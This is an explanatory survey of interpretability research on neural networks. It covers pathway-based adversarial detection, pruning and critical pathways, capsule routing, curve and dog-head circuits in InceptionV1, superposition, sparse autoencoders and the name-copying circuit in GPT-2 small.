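Unaltered images of digits almost always stay on the merged path of their predicted class, while adversarial images often leave it. In AlexNet, this difference was largest in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones. Adversarial images also fit the path of the network's second choice unusually well, because the second choice is often the original class.

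Qiu and colleagues built a detector from a weighted sum of these two measurements and tested it against six kinds of attack. For attacks that accept any wrong class, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet-5. On ImageNet it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for one attack. For an attack aimed at a chosen class, it reached 0.94 on AlexNet. The detector also worked on kinds of attack missing from its training data, and did so better than a similar detector based on Wang's gates. Tracing only the last few layers was enough, and took less than a second per image.

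All six attacks were standard ones, not designed to evade the detector. Qiu and colleagues mention an earlier detector, MagNet, that failed once attackers made slightly larger changes. Even a detector that was impossible to evade would show only that altered images leave a different trace in the network. A set of neurons can identify an image without causing the network's answer.

### Pruning through neurons that were off

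In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues examined whether the small pathways that preserve a prediction are the ones the original network used. They started from Wang and colleagues' finding that about 87% of VGG-16 can be removed without changing the prediction. Methods of this kind use pruning, which means they try to remove as many neurons as possible while changing the output as little as possible.

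But removing a neuron changes the inputs of the next layer. If the neuron was holding another one below zero, removing it switches the other one on. In the cat-and-dog network, for example, setting x1 to zero switches on h2. A pruned network can therefore reach the same answer using neurons that were off when the full network reached it.

To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately perverse pruning procedure:

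1. Estimate how much the output would change without each neuron, as the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest estimate, but never one whose estimate is zero.
3. Recalculate the estimates and repeat until only the desired number of neurons is left.

A neuron that is off has an estimate of zero, so ordinary pruning would remove it first. This procedure leaves it in and removes active neurons instead, including some that were keeping it off. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the procedure cut VGG-16 to 10% of its neurons, still with the goal of leaving the response unchanged. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been off in the original network.

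This procedure proves that preserving the prediction is not enough to identify the neurons behind it, though nobody would use it to explain a decision. Wang's method has a milder form of the same problem. When every gate started at 1, about 8% of the neurons in its pathways had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways matched the originally active neurons much less closely. Wang and colleagues had started the gates at 1 without discussing the choice, and Khakzar and colleagues think that starting value is why Wang's pathways made sense.

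The procedures also identified different neurons as critical. Of the pathways found by pruning, only those found with gates that started at 1 overlapped noticeably with pathways chosen by the neurons' contributions. The same image and network can therefore yield quite different "critical" pathways, depending on the gates' starting values.

Khakzar and colleagues illustrated the difference by generating images that maximise the class score using only the pathway. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of neurons removed, pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while those from the perverse procedure and the randomly started gates produced images resembling noise.

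### Choosing neurons by their contribution

Their remedy is to measure every neuron's contribution in the intact network and keep the neurons that contribute most. Nothing is removed until the measuring is over, so no neuron can switch on along the way. They tried two measures. One is the estimate from the perverse procedure, calculated once:

c(j) = |a(j) · ∂score/∂a(j)|

The other measure applies integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels, raising the activation from zero to its actual value in 50 steps. This approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a neuron's effect over every possible combination of the other neurons in its layer. Both measures assign a contribution of exactly zero to a neuron that is off, so it can't enter the pathway.

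For the input (3, 1), the first measure gives 10 for h1, 0 for h2 and 5 for h3. A one-neuron pathway is again h1, but a two-neuron pathway also includes h3. Taking the absolute value allows a pathway to include evidence against the class, which gates and effective paths leave out.

Khakzar and colleagues chose to treat zero as the absence of a feature, so their method can't give credit to inactive neurons. But a neuron that responds to dogs' snouts is off for most photographs of cats, and its inactivity is arguably part of the reason the network doesn't classify them as dogs. The result about pruning doesn't depend on this choice, since a neuron that became active only after pruning was not active in the calculation to be explained.

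They then turned each pathway into a heat map, which they call the pathway gradient. Instead of deleting the neurons outside the pathway, they freeze each one at its original activation. The score stays the same, but a change in the input can now reach the output only through the pathway. If only h1 is free, the cat score becomes:

cat = 2 · (2·x1 − x2) + 0 − 5 = 4·x1 − 2·x2 − 5

The 0 and the −5 are the frozen contributions of h2 and h3. At (3, 1) the formula gives 5, as it should, and the pathway gradient is 4 for x1 and −2 for x2.

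Khakzar and colleagues proved that such a frozen network is locally linear, meaning that one weighted sum of the inputs gives the exact score for all inputs close enough to the original. The formula can change only where a neuron switches on or off, and frozen neurons cannot switch. Every neuron in the pathway has a sum above zero, and its distance from switching is that sum divided by the length of its gradient, |z(j)| / ‖∇z(j)‖. For h1, this distance is 5 / √5, or about 2.2. No neuron switches if the input moves less than the smallest of these distances, which is always above zero. The proof does not establish how large this region is in a deep network, where it may be tiny.

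### Testing the pathway gradient

When Khakzar and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50's weights with random ones, the maps changed, so the maps passed the randomisation test. In a second test, the researchers deleted the pixels ranked lowest in each map and measured how much the output changed. In a third, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new network on the damaged images. If the new network is still accurate, the deleted pixels were not essential. Retraining also avoids the usual objection to deleting pixels, which is that the network has never seen images with holes in them. The third test took 105 training runs, so they used two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds).

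| Heat map | Delete lowest-ranked pixels, ImageNet | Delete highest-ranked and retrain, CIFAR-10 | Delete highest-ranked and retrain, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Input times gradient | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, first measure | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients on neurons | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

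Lower numbers are better throughout. Measuring contributions at the neurons clearly worked better than applying the same formulas to the pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because a neuron responds to a whole group of related pixels, while removing one pixel from an object changes almost nothing.

They also take the results as confirmation that the pathways contain the critical neurons. This inference is weaker because the tests check pixels, and Grad-CAM does about as well without using pathways. More direct evidence is that the neurons were active in the original network and that the images generated from the pathways resemble the input.

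### Following pixels forward

In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) traced in the opposite direction, from single pixels to the channels they reach. Their method passes each pixel's value through the filters of a trained VGG-16, and uses the activations for the actual image to decide which neurons are on and which values survive pooling. It gives every pixel a strength at each of 5,696 channels in 18 layers. They used CIFAR-10 and images of one or several handwritten digits.

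The method adds 1 to every weight before multiplying, so these strengths are not contributions to the score. In the cat-and-dog network, the weight from x1 to h1 would change from 2 to 3, and the weight from x2 to h1 would change from −1 to 0. Weights in a network like VGG-16 are usually far smaller than 1, so the added 1 probably dominates. The strengths may therefore reflect the pixel's brightness and the number of open connections more than anything the network has learned.

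Lyu and colleagues checked their pathways against other measurements. For a few images, the ten strongest pathways in each layer covered nearly all of the ten channels most important for the classification. Across 60 CIFAR-10 images, pathways differed between classes by more than chance would explain. The comparison with Grad-CAM is uninformative because Grad-CAM gave the same map for all 12 images. The team had to compute it at a middle layer because the images were so small.

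They also studied 400 adversarial images. In one example, an image of a deer was altered so that the network classified it as an aeroplane. In the deeper layers, its pathways moved towards those of a real aeroplane, much as Wang and colleagues had found. But across all layers, the altered images were further from real members of the new class than the originals were. None of these checks involved removing a pathway to see whether the class changed, so they offer little support for the claim that the pathways reveal causes.

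### Images that take the same route

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) defines a path as a sequence of clusters instead of a set of neurons. For each of several layers, the method records the activations for thousands of images and sorts them into a few clusters of similar patterns. It then assigns a new image to the nearest cluster in each layer, and the cluster numbers in order, such as 2 → 5 → 1, are the image's path. A person can look at the other images on the same path and see what they share.

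Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested this on a network with a known fault. They pasted a red patch on most of the cat pictures in CIFAR-10 and a blue patch on most of the dogs. The network classified 96.5% of such pictures correctly but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned the patches and not the animals. Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

| Cluster path | Images | Animals | Patches |
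|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 4,526 dogs, 52 cats | 4,576 blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 cats, 41 dogs | 4,567 red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 431 dogs, 416 cats | mixed colours |

At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path must have had blue patches. The paths therefore follow the patch even when it conflicts with the animal. This is convincing evidence that the paths reflect what this network learned.

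The second test used a network that classifies photographs of celebrities by hair colour or as bald. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a separate program to predict the network's answer from the path. It was right for 71% of images when given only the cluster in the last layer, and for 81% when given the whole path. Using 15 clusters in the last layer instead of five raised accuracy to about 90%, where it levelled off. They call this accuracy faithfulness, but it measures only how well the path predicts the network's answer.

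Inspecting the paths suggested that the network uses some shortcuts. Most of the pictures that followed one path for grey hair showed men in formal suits, and so did the only misclassified picture on that path. Changing the clothes in the pictures would show whether the network relies on them.

The method also works on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. With clusters in four of its layers, 800,000 paths were possible but only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. The language model GPT-4o mini suggested names for the differences between neighbouring paths, such as "cool blue hues". In separate tests on three smaller networks, unusual paths helped identify images unlike the training data, with an average AUC of 0.97. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that the paths show correlations, not causes. They present the paths as a complement to work on circuits,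 which looks for the neurons responsible.

### Networks that calculate their own routes

A capsule network calculates routes between its layers as part of classifying an image. A capsule is a group of neurons whose activations together describe one thing, such as an object or part of one. The overall size of these activations indicates whether the thing is present, and their pattern describes properties such as its position and angle. For each image, a routing algorithm calculates how strongly each capsule passes its output to each capsule in the next layer. The final layer has one capsule per class.

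Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Capsule Networks for Image Classification by Routing Path Visualization*, use these routing strengths to calculate how much of each image region reaches a given capsule. This produces a heat map for any capsule, including those in the middle of the network. They report that the maps locate the predicted object precisely, although the networks were trained with only class labels. As with other heat maps, this makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the network's computation.

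Bhullar, Ali and Welch (2022), in *A Package for the Automated Classification of Images Containing Supernova Light Echoes*, had earlier used the technique to search for light echoes, the faint reflections of exploding stars off interstellar dust. They had only 350 small telescope images, half of them with an echo. Their capsule network, with 216,608 weights, classified about 90% of 50 test images correctly. They then ran it on more than 13,000 large images that a researcher had spent a year inspecting by eye. It found light echoes that the researcher had missed, and the maps showed where to look for them. People could check these finds by eye, which makes them better evidence than the test score alone.

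The maps have also revealed a possible shortcut. *Showing AI's Work* (Safdari, 2026) reports that a network that identified types of brain tumour from MRI scans sometimes used the outline of the skull or the position of the slice as well as the tumour. This may be because certain types of tumour appeared mostly at certain slice positions in the training data. Retraining the network on scans without the skull, or with the same slice positions for every type of tumour, would test this explanation.

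Interpreting a route also requires knowing what each capsule on it represents. Capsule networks are supposed to assemble objects from their parts, so that a capsule for a face receives input from capsules for eyes and a mouth. Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, tested this on digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. They traced the most relevant capsules and filters, removed them to see how far performance fell, and mapped the image regions they responded to. Their results suggest that capsules separate properties less cleanly than researchers often claim, and that the links between capsules do not strictly follow parts and wholes. A strong route between two capsules is therefore not enough to conclude that one detects a part of what the other detects, even though the routing strengths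 are exact numbers from the network's calculation.

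## From 2020: circuits of neurons in an image classifier

Pathways and routing strengths show which parts of a network a decision runs through, but not what each part computes. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues first established what single neurons respond to, then used this to interpret the weights between them. A connection could then mean, for example, "wheels at the bottom count towards a car". They call a set of features and the weights that link them a circuit.

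The team, then at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. It has around 10,000 neurons, counting each filter once even though the network applies it at many positions in the image. The layer numbers below treat each of its larger blocks as one layer.

### Making an image that excites a neuron

To name a neuron, the team relied heavily on feature visualisation, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains in detail. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

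1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute how much the chosen neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times.

In the cat-and-dog network, h1 computes 2·x1 − x2, so this procedure raises x1 to its highest allowed value and lowers x2 to its lowest.

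Without restrictions, the procedure usually produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but has no recognisable content. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. Researchers suppress them by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or by randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up. They can also limit the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the second network.

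An advantage of optimised images over photographs is that the procedure adds something only if it raises the neuron's activation, whereas a photograph that excites the neuron also contains many things that merely accompany the cause. But the procedure usually gives just one extreme example, so Olah and his co-authors generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. One neuron's single image had suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

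### When the picture misleads

An image optimised to excite a neuron as much as possible may not show how that neuron responds to real photographs. Suppose a neuron computes x1 + 10·ReLU(x2 − 5), and x2 never exceeds 5 in a real photograph, so the neuron responds only to x1 there. If the optimisation starts with x2 above 5, it raises x2 ten times as fast as x1, and the finished image mostly shows x2.

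In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that this can happen in real networks. They added circuits that made the visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the networks' normal behaviour on photographs. They also found that unmanipulated networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, and proved that visualisation can reliably reveal the behaviour of only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

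Like the perverse pruning procedure of Khakzar and colleagues, the built-in circuits show that a method can fail, but not how often it does. The result for unmanipulated networks is more worrying, because those are the networks people want to understand. The proof shows that visualisations alone can't guarantee that a label is right. A particular label may still be right, but it needs support from another kind of evidence.

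### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which its authors describe as deliberately speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which may be a single neuron or a mixture of several, and people can understand it.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
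- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The team calls this universality.

The evidence for universality was anecdotal. The team had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in AlexNet, VGG-19, a ResNet and InceptionV1, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They pointed out that neurons in two networks can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. One might respond to the texture of fur, for example, and the other to a dog's body. Proving universality would require comparing the circuits as well as the activations. The other two claims don't depend on universality, but if it doesn't hold, researchers would have to start again with every new network.

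### A car detector built from windows and wheels

The weights in a convolutional filter form a grid, so they show where an earlier feature has to appear, as well as whether it raises or lowers the later feature's activation.

A neuron in the eighth layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its strongest inputs include detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows increase its activation at the top of its field of view and decrease it at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. Car bodies also increase it, especially in the lower part. The weights therefore match the usual layout of a car seen from the side.

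A simplified version with weights of 1 and −1 (invented, and without the car body) makes the arrangement explicit:

car = ReLU(windows at top − windows at bottom + wheels at bottom − wheels at top)

If each detector outputs either 1 or 0, the weighted sum is 2 for an upright car and −2 for an upside-down one. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, even though all the parts are present. A heat map that marked the windows and wheels would not show whether the calculation used their positions.

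The weights show how the network detects cars in general. Explaining its response to a single photograph also requires the activations, as with Olden's totals for the cat score.

### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit across four layers that recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces. In the first three layers, one group of neurons responds to heads that face left and a mirrored group responds to heads that face right. Each group inhibits the other, which sharpens the difference between them. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to heads facing either way.

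With invented weights again, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

- left = ReLU(l − r)
- right = ReLU(r − l)
- head = left + right

If l is 5 and r is 1, head is 4. Swapping the values also gives 4, so the final neuron doesn't depend on the direction. If both are 5, head is 0. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit behaves somewhat like this "one or the other but not both" rule.

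Position matters here too. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the areas that excite the neuron extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts end up at the same point.

The circuit surprised its discoverers because the network could have used a simpler solution, responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They also found more direct connections that bypass the left and right groups, so parts of a head influence the later neurons in other ways too. In 2020 they still planned to test their account by editing the weights. Until someone does that, their account of the dog-head circuit is a plausible reading of the connections, with less evidence than there is for the curve detectors.

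### The evidence for curve detectors

The team examined ten neurons in the fifth layer far more thoroughly than any others. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover the full circle. Curves are a good test case because anyone can draw them to order and because the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

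| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The images reliably show curves |
| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves at the expected orientation, weaker ones from imperfect curves |
| Drawn curves | The neurons respond near the expected orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's activation falls, that of the neuron for the next orientation rises |
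| Incoming weights | They describe a procedure for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | They lead to detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Weights set by hand | Artificial neurons respond much like the originals |

The first four concern behaviour, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports them in detail. Many of the photographs that activated one of the neurons most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The team ruled this out by multiplying the previous layer's activations by the weights into the neuron and visualising the result, which showed that the contributions came from the curved edges.

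Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the neuron's activation, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The groups matched different levels of activation well. When the neuron was strongly active, the picture reliably contained a curve.

The evidence is strong that curves activate the neuron and that its strongest activations indicate a curve, but weaker that the neuron has no other use. Strong activations are so rare that most images labelled "curve" caused weak activation or none. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation, and images with other labels accounted for the other 45%. *Curve Detectors* attributes this partly to labelling errors, because many of the other images contained subtle curves that became visible when the team displayed the contributions. Cammarata had also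 begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. This explanation is plausible, but the person who checked for missed curves already expected to find them.

Drawn curves gave the team better control. The best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons kept responding when the curve's colour, brightness or radius changed. They responded less to angles than to curves, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner. But some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" therefore describes a neuron's typical response, but it isn't enough to predict the exact activation for a given image.

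Olah and colleagues also found a family of neurons they had not expected, which helps to answer the objection that they found curves because they were looking for them. These high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which often indicates the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team discovered the feature by studying the network and were initially confused by it, but they say that the same seven kinds of evidence support it.

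### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds its curve detectors. Neurons in the early layers detect short edges. Later layers join these edges into line fragments, then into longer lines and small curves. Neurons in the fifth layer combine those to detect full curves.

In the last step, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a small curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights trace out the curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The full detector therefore adds up the evidence for small pieces of curve at the points where they should be. Small curves of the opposite orientation count as evidence against the full curve at every point. Full detectors with other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

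Because the detectors are rotated copies of one another, someone who understands one largely understands the other nine. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the circuit contains around 50,000 weights, but this repetition reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

In InceptionV1, the signal between the two layers passes through a smaller set of intermediate neurons with a ReLU. For this reading, the team multiplied the weights before and after these neurons and treated the product as a single connection. Like Olden and Jackson's signed products, this shortcut ignores whether each intermediate neuron is on. It is less risky for the curve detectors because the team also measured the detectors' responses to images. Many smaller weights also remain unexplained.

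### Replacing the neurons by hand

In the most demanding test, one of the researchers set the circuit's weights by hand instead of training it, based on the account above and, as Shah describes it, without looking at the original network's values. *Curve Circuits* reports that, for drawn curves, the activations of the hand-set neurons "approximate" those of the original neurons over a range of radii and orientations. According to Shah, the hand-set neurons are less robust because they don't cope with colours and textures as the originals do.

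The team also put the hand-made neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the trained ones. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of research problems, Neel Nanda says this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He still lists how well people can hand-code curve detectors, including colour, as an open question.

Lillicrap and Kording's standard for understanding is being able to write the classifier directly, and the artificial curve detectors meet a version of it for one small part of a network. They are also better evidence than a label that fits the pictures, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not have produced working neurons. But a working copy proves only that the described procedure is enough to detect curves. The artificial neurons lack the trained neurons' response to colour and texture, and the 50,000 weights are only around 1% of the network.

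### How much of InceptionV1 the team covered

The team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network's neurons, into families such as edges, lines, curves and textures. They studied some families in depth, spent only a few minutes on other neurons, and used some families only as convenient categories.

The team had expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors, but the work took months. *Curve Detectors* argues that this overstates the effort needed, since the team had understood the basics at first glance and spent the rest of the time on details and checks. That may be true of curves, but in the deepest layer the team found almost no neurons it could interpret, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The examples from deeper layers, such as cars and dogs, were individual successes in a part of the network that nobody had mapped.

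### The neuron that responds to cats and cars

One neuron in the tenth layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. Feature visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the neuron is not responding to a shared property, such as a shape common to headlights and eyes. Photographs support the same reading.

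Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, such as "cat face counts towards wheel". You can't tell from the weight alone which of these matter. In a network full of such neurons, knowing every weight exactly would not give you a readable circuit.

The car detector led the team to a possible explanation. The eighth layer has a neuron that detects cars and apparently nothing else. The team found no equally clean car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron connected strongly to several neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs. The team inferred that the network had separated out the car feature and then deliberately, "in some sense", mixed it with others.

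They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can compute from the pattern of activations which one is present. A layer with n neurons has only n directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The layer could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, although the features would interfere with one another somewhat.

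The evidence for this came from a single circuit. The team showed that the car feature fed into the dog neurons, but did not show that later neurons recovered it from them. Cammarata now considers the original reading a mistake. Dog and car detectors may instead share some useful simpler property, in which case the connections would not be a form of storage.

### When a network benefits from superposition

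The smallest example has two features and one hidden neuron. Let x1 and x2 each be 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 otherwise. The network stores h = x1 − x2 (without a ReLU) and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1, which is also correct. If both are present, h is 0 and both outputs are 0, when they should be 1.

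Whether sharing a neuron is worthwhile depends on how often the two features occur. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The shared neuron makes two errors when both are present, so it averages 2p² errors. A neuron that stores only x1, and always outputs 0 for x2, averages p errors. Sharing is better when p is less than one half. If p is 0.1, sharing averages 0.02 errors and storing one feature averages 0.1.

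In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden neurons and then restore it. When the features were usually all present, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than they had hidden neurons. One network stored five features in two hidden neurons, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

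In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading for each of its neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings and leaves 0.69 for the real one. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, both of their readings fall to zero, and the network gives a positive reading for the feature between them instead. This error is uncommon when features are rare.

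These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and they identify conditions that favour it. They are not evidence that superposition explains the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in advance and set how often each occurred, but nobody has a list of the features in photographs and their frequencies.

### Splitting neurons into features

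If a layer does store more features than it has neurons, researchers have to find the right directions before they can read a circuit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of directions d(i), each multiplied by the strength f(i) of a feature:

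x ≈ b + Σ over i of f(i) · d(i)

Here b is a constant. In its simplest form, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the strengths. The penalty favours descriptions that use only a few features at a time, much as Wang and colleagues' penalty on open gates favours small pathways.

Gorton trained such autoencoders on the five early layers that the original team had sorted into families. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs and were trained on 5 billion sets of activations. Their features include several new curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* had reported gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons cover, and other neurons that respond to two different orientations seemed to help fill those gaps. Some of Gorton's features respond to single orientations inside the gaps, and studying the network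 one neuron at a time would not have revealed them.

The autoencoder also divided some neurons into simpler parts. The original team could not categorise one neuron in the second layer, but Gorton's features separate its responses into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex edges. Another neuron had seemed to respond to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

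The most revealing case is a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature weakened and the two curve detectors strengthened.

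This fits the idea that two features share the neuron, but it also shows that the answer depends on a setting the researcher chooses. A large enough penalty could split something the network uses as a unit. Ablating the single-curve features and checking whether later neurons respond to them separately would help decide between these readings. Gorton presents the results as examples and leaves open how typical they are.

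*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) points out that ordinary autoencoders can waste much of their capacity on features that never become active. In one with 34 million features, only 12 million were in use, and in other cases as many as 90% may never activate. The study therefore uses autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of features, k, to be active at once. Earlier work had extracted interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

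An autoencoder describes the activations in one layer but doesn't show how the network computes them from the layer before. Researchers who study language models have addressed this with transcoders, which imitate that calculation.

### Extracting circuits for whole categories

The InceptionV1 team spent months tracing the circuits of one family of neurons by hand, so researchers have also looked for ways to isolate circuits automatically. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a sparse circuit for each of many categories and compares them. The overlap depended heavily on which categories were compared, with some pairs sharing less than 1% of their circuitry and others more than 99%.

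The study also proposes that the full network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between these circuits. If so, a circuit extracted for one category only partly explains how the network chooses between categories. The cat-and-dog network has the same problem. For the input (3, 1), h1 alone is enough to produce "cat", but h1 also lowers the dog score by 5, cancelling the 5 that h3 adds. A circuit that contains only the evidence for "cat" would omit this inhibition and so would not explain why the dog score was lower.

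Automatic extraction also lacks part of what made the curve circuit convincing. A program can identify which connections a category needs and measure how many it shares with another category, but these results don't show which features the connections link. Researchers knew what each part of the curve circuit responded to, could describe its steps in a few sentences and could build a working replacement.

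## From 2022: tracing how language models choose the next word

A language model chooses its next word by classification, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 classes. To explain why it chose "Mary", researchers have to find what raised the score for "Mary" above the others, as they would for an image classifier that chose "cat". But language models also contain attention heads, whose connection strengths depend on the text.

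### Paths that change with the prompt

An attention head's "query" and "key" weights determine how much attention one position pays to another, and its "value" and "output" weights determine what the head copies. When a head carries information from position i to position j, it adds this to the list of numbers at position j:

A(i → j) · V · x(i)

Here x(i) is the list of numbers at position i, and V is the product of the value and output weights. A(i → j) is the attention from position j to position i. It is a number between 0 and 1, and for each j the values over all i add up to 1.

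Suppose, for illustration, that a head adds 10 to the score of a name that has its full attention. If it gives "Mary" an attention of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, it adds 9 to the score for "Mary" and 1 to that for "John". A different earlier sentence might change the attention to 0.2 and 0.8, and the head would then add more to the score for "John", using the same weights.

There are also too many paths to list. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every layer, a signal can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths before counting the positions in the text or the MLP layers.

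### Copying activations from one run into another

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model affect its output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. Ablation usually sets the activation to zero or to an average instead.

In the cat-and-dog network, the input (3, 1) gives hidden activations of 5, 0 and 5 and the class cat. The input (3, 4) gives 2, 1 and 11 and the class dog. Copying h1 = 2 from the second run into the first lowers the cat score from 5 to −1 and raises the dog score from 0 to 3, so changing h1 alone changes the class. The patched activations are 2, 0 and 5, which the real input (1.8, 1.6) also produces. This makes the result easier to trust than one obtained by setting h1 to zero, which creates a combination no input can produce. Patching can also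 create impossible combinations, as copying h2 instead would here.

Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. If the cat score receives the new value of h1 but the dog score receives the old one, the cat score is −1 and the dog score is 0. The class still changes to dog, so changing what h1 sends to "cat" is enough to change the class. To measure this direct effect in a language model, the researcher freezes all other attention heads at their original values.

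### How GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". (This is a different Wang from the one who put gates on the channels of VGG-16.) The model was tested on many such sentences, generated from 15 templates. It scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's score was 3.56 higher on average. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

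For comparison, they replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, which removes the information about who has already appeared twice. They then worked backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that directly affect the scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | What the heads do |
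|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
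| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Take over if the name movers are removed |

In the main route, the model finds the name that occurs twice, turns attention away from it, and copies the remaining name.
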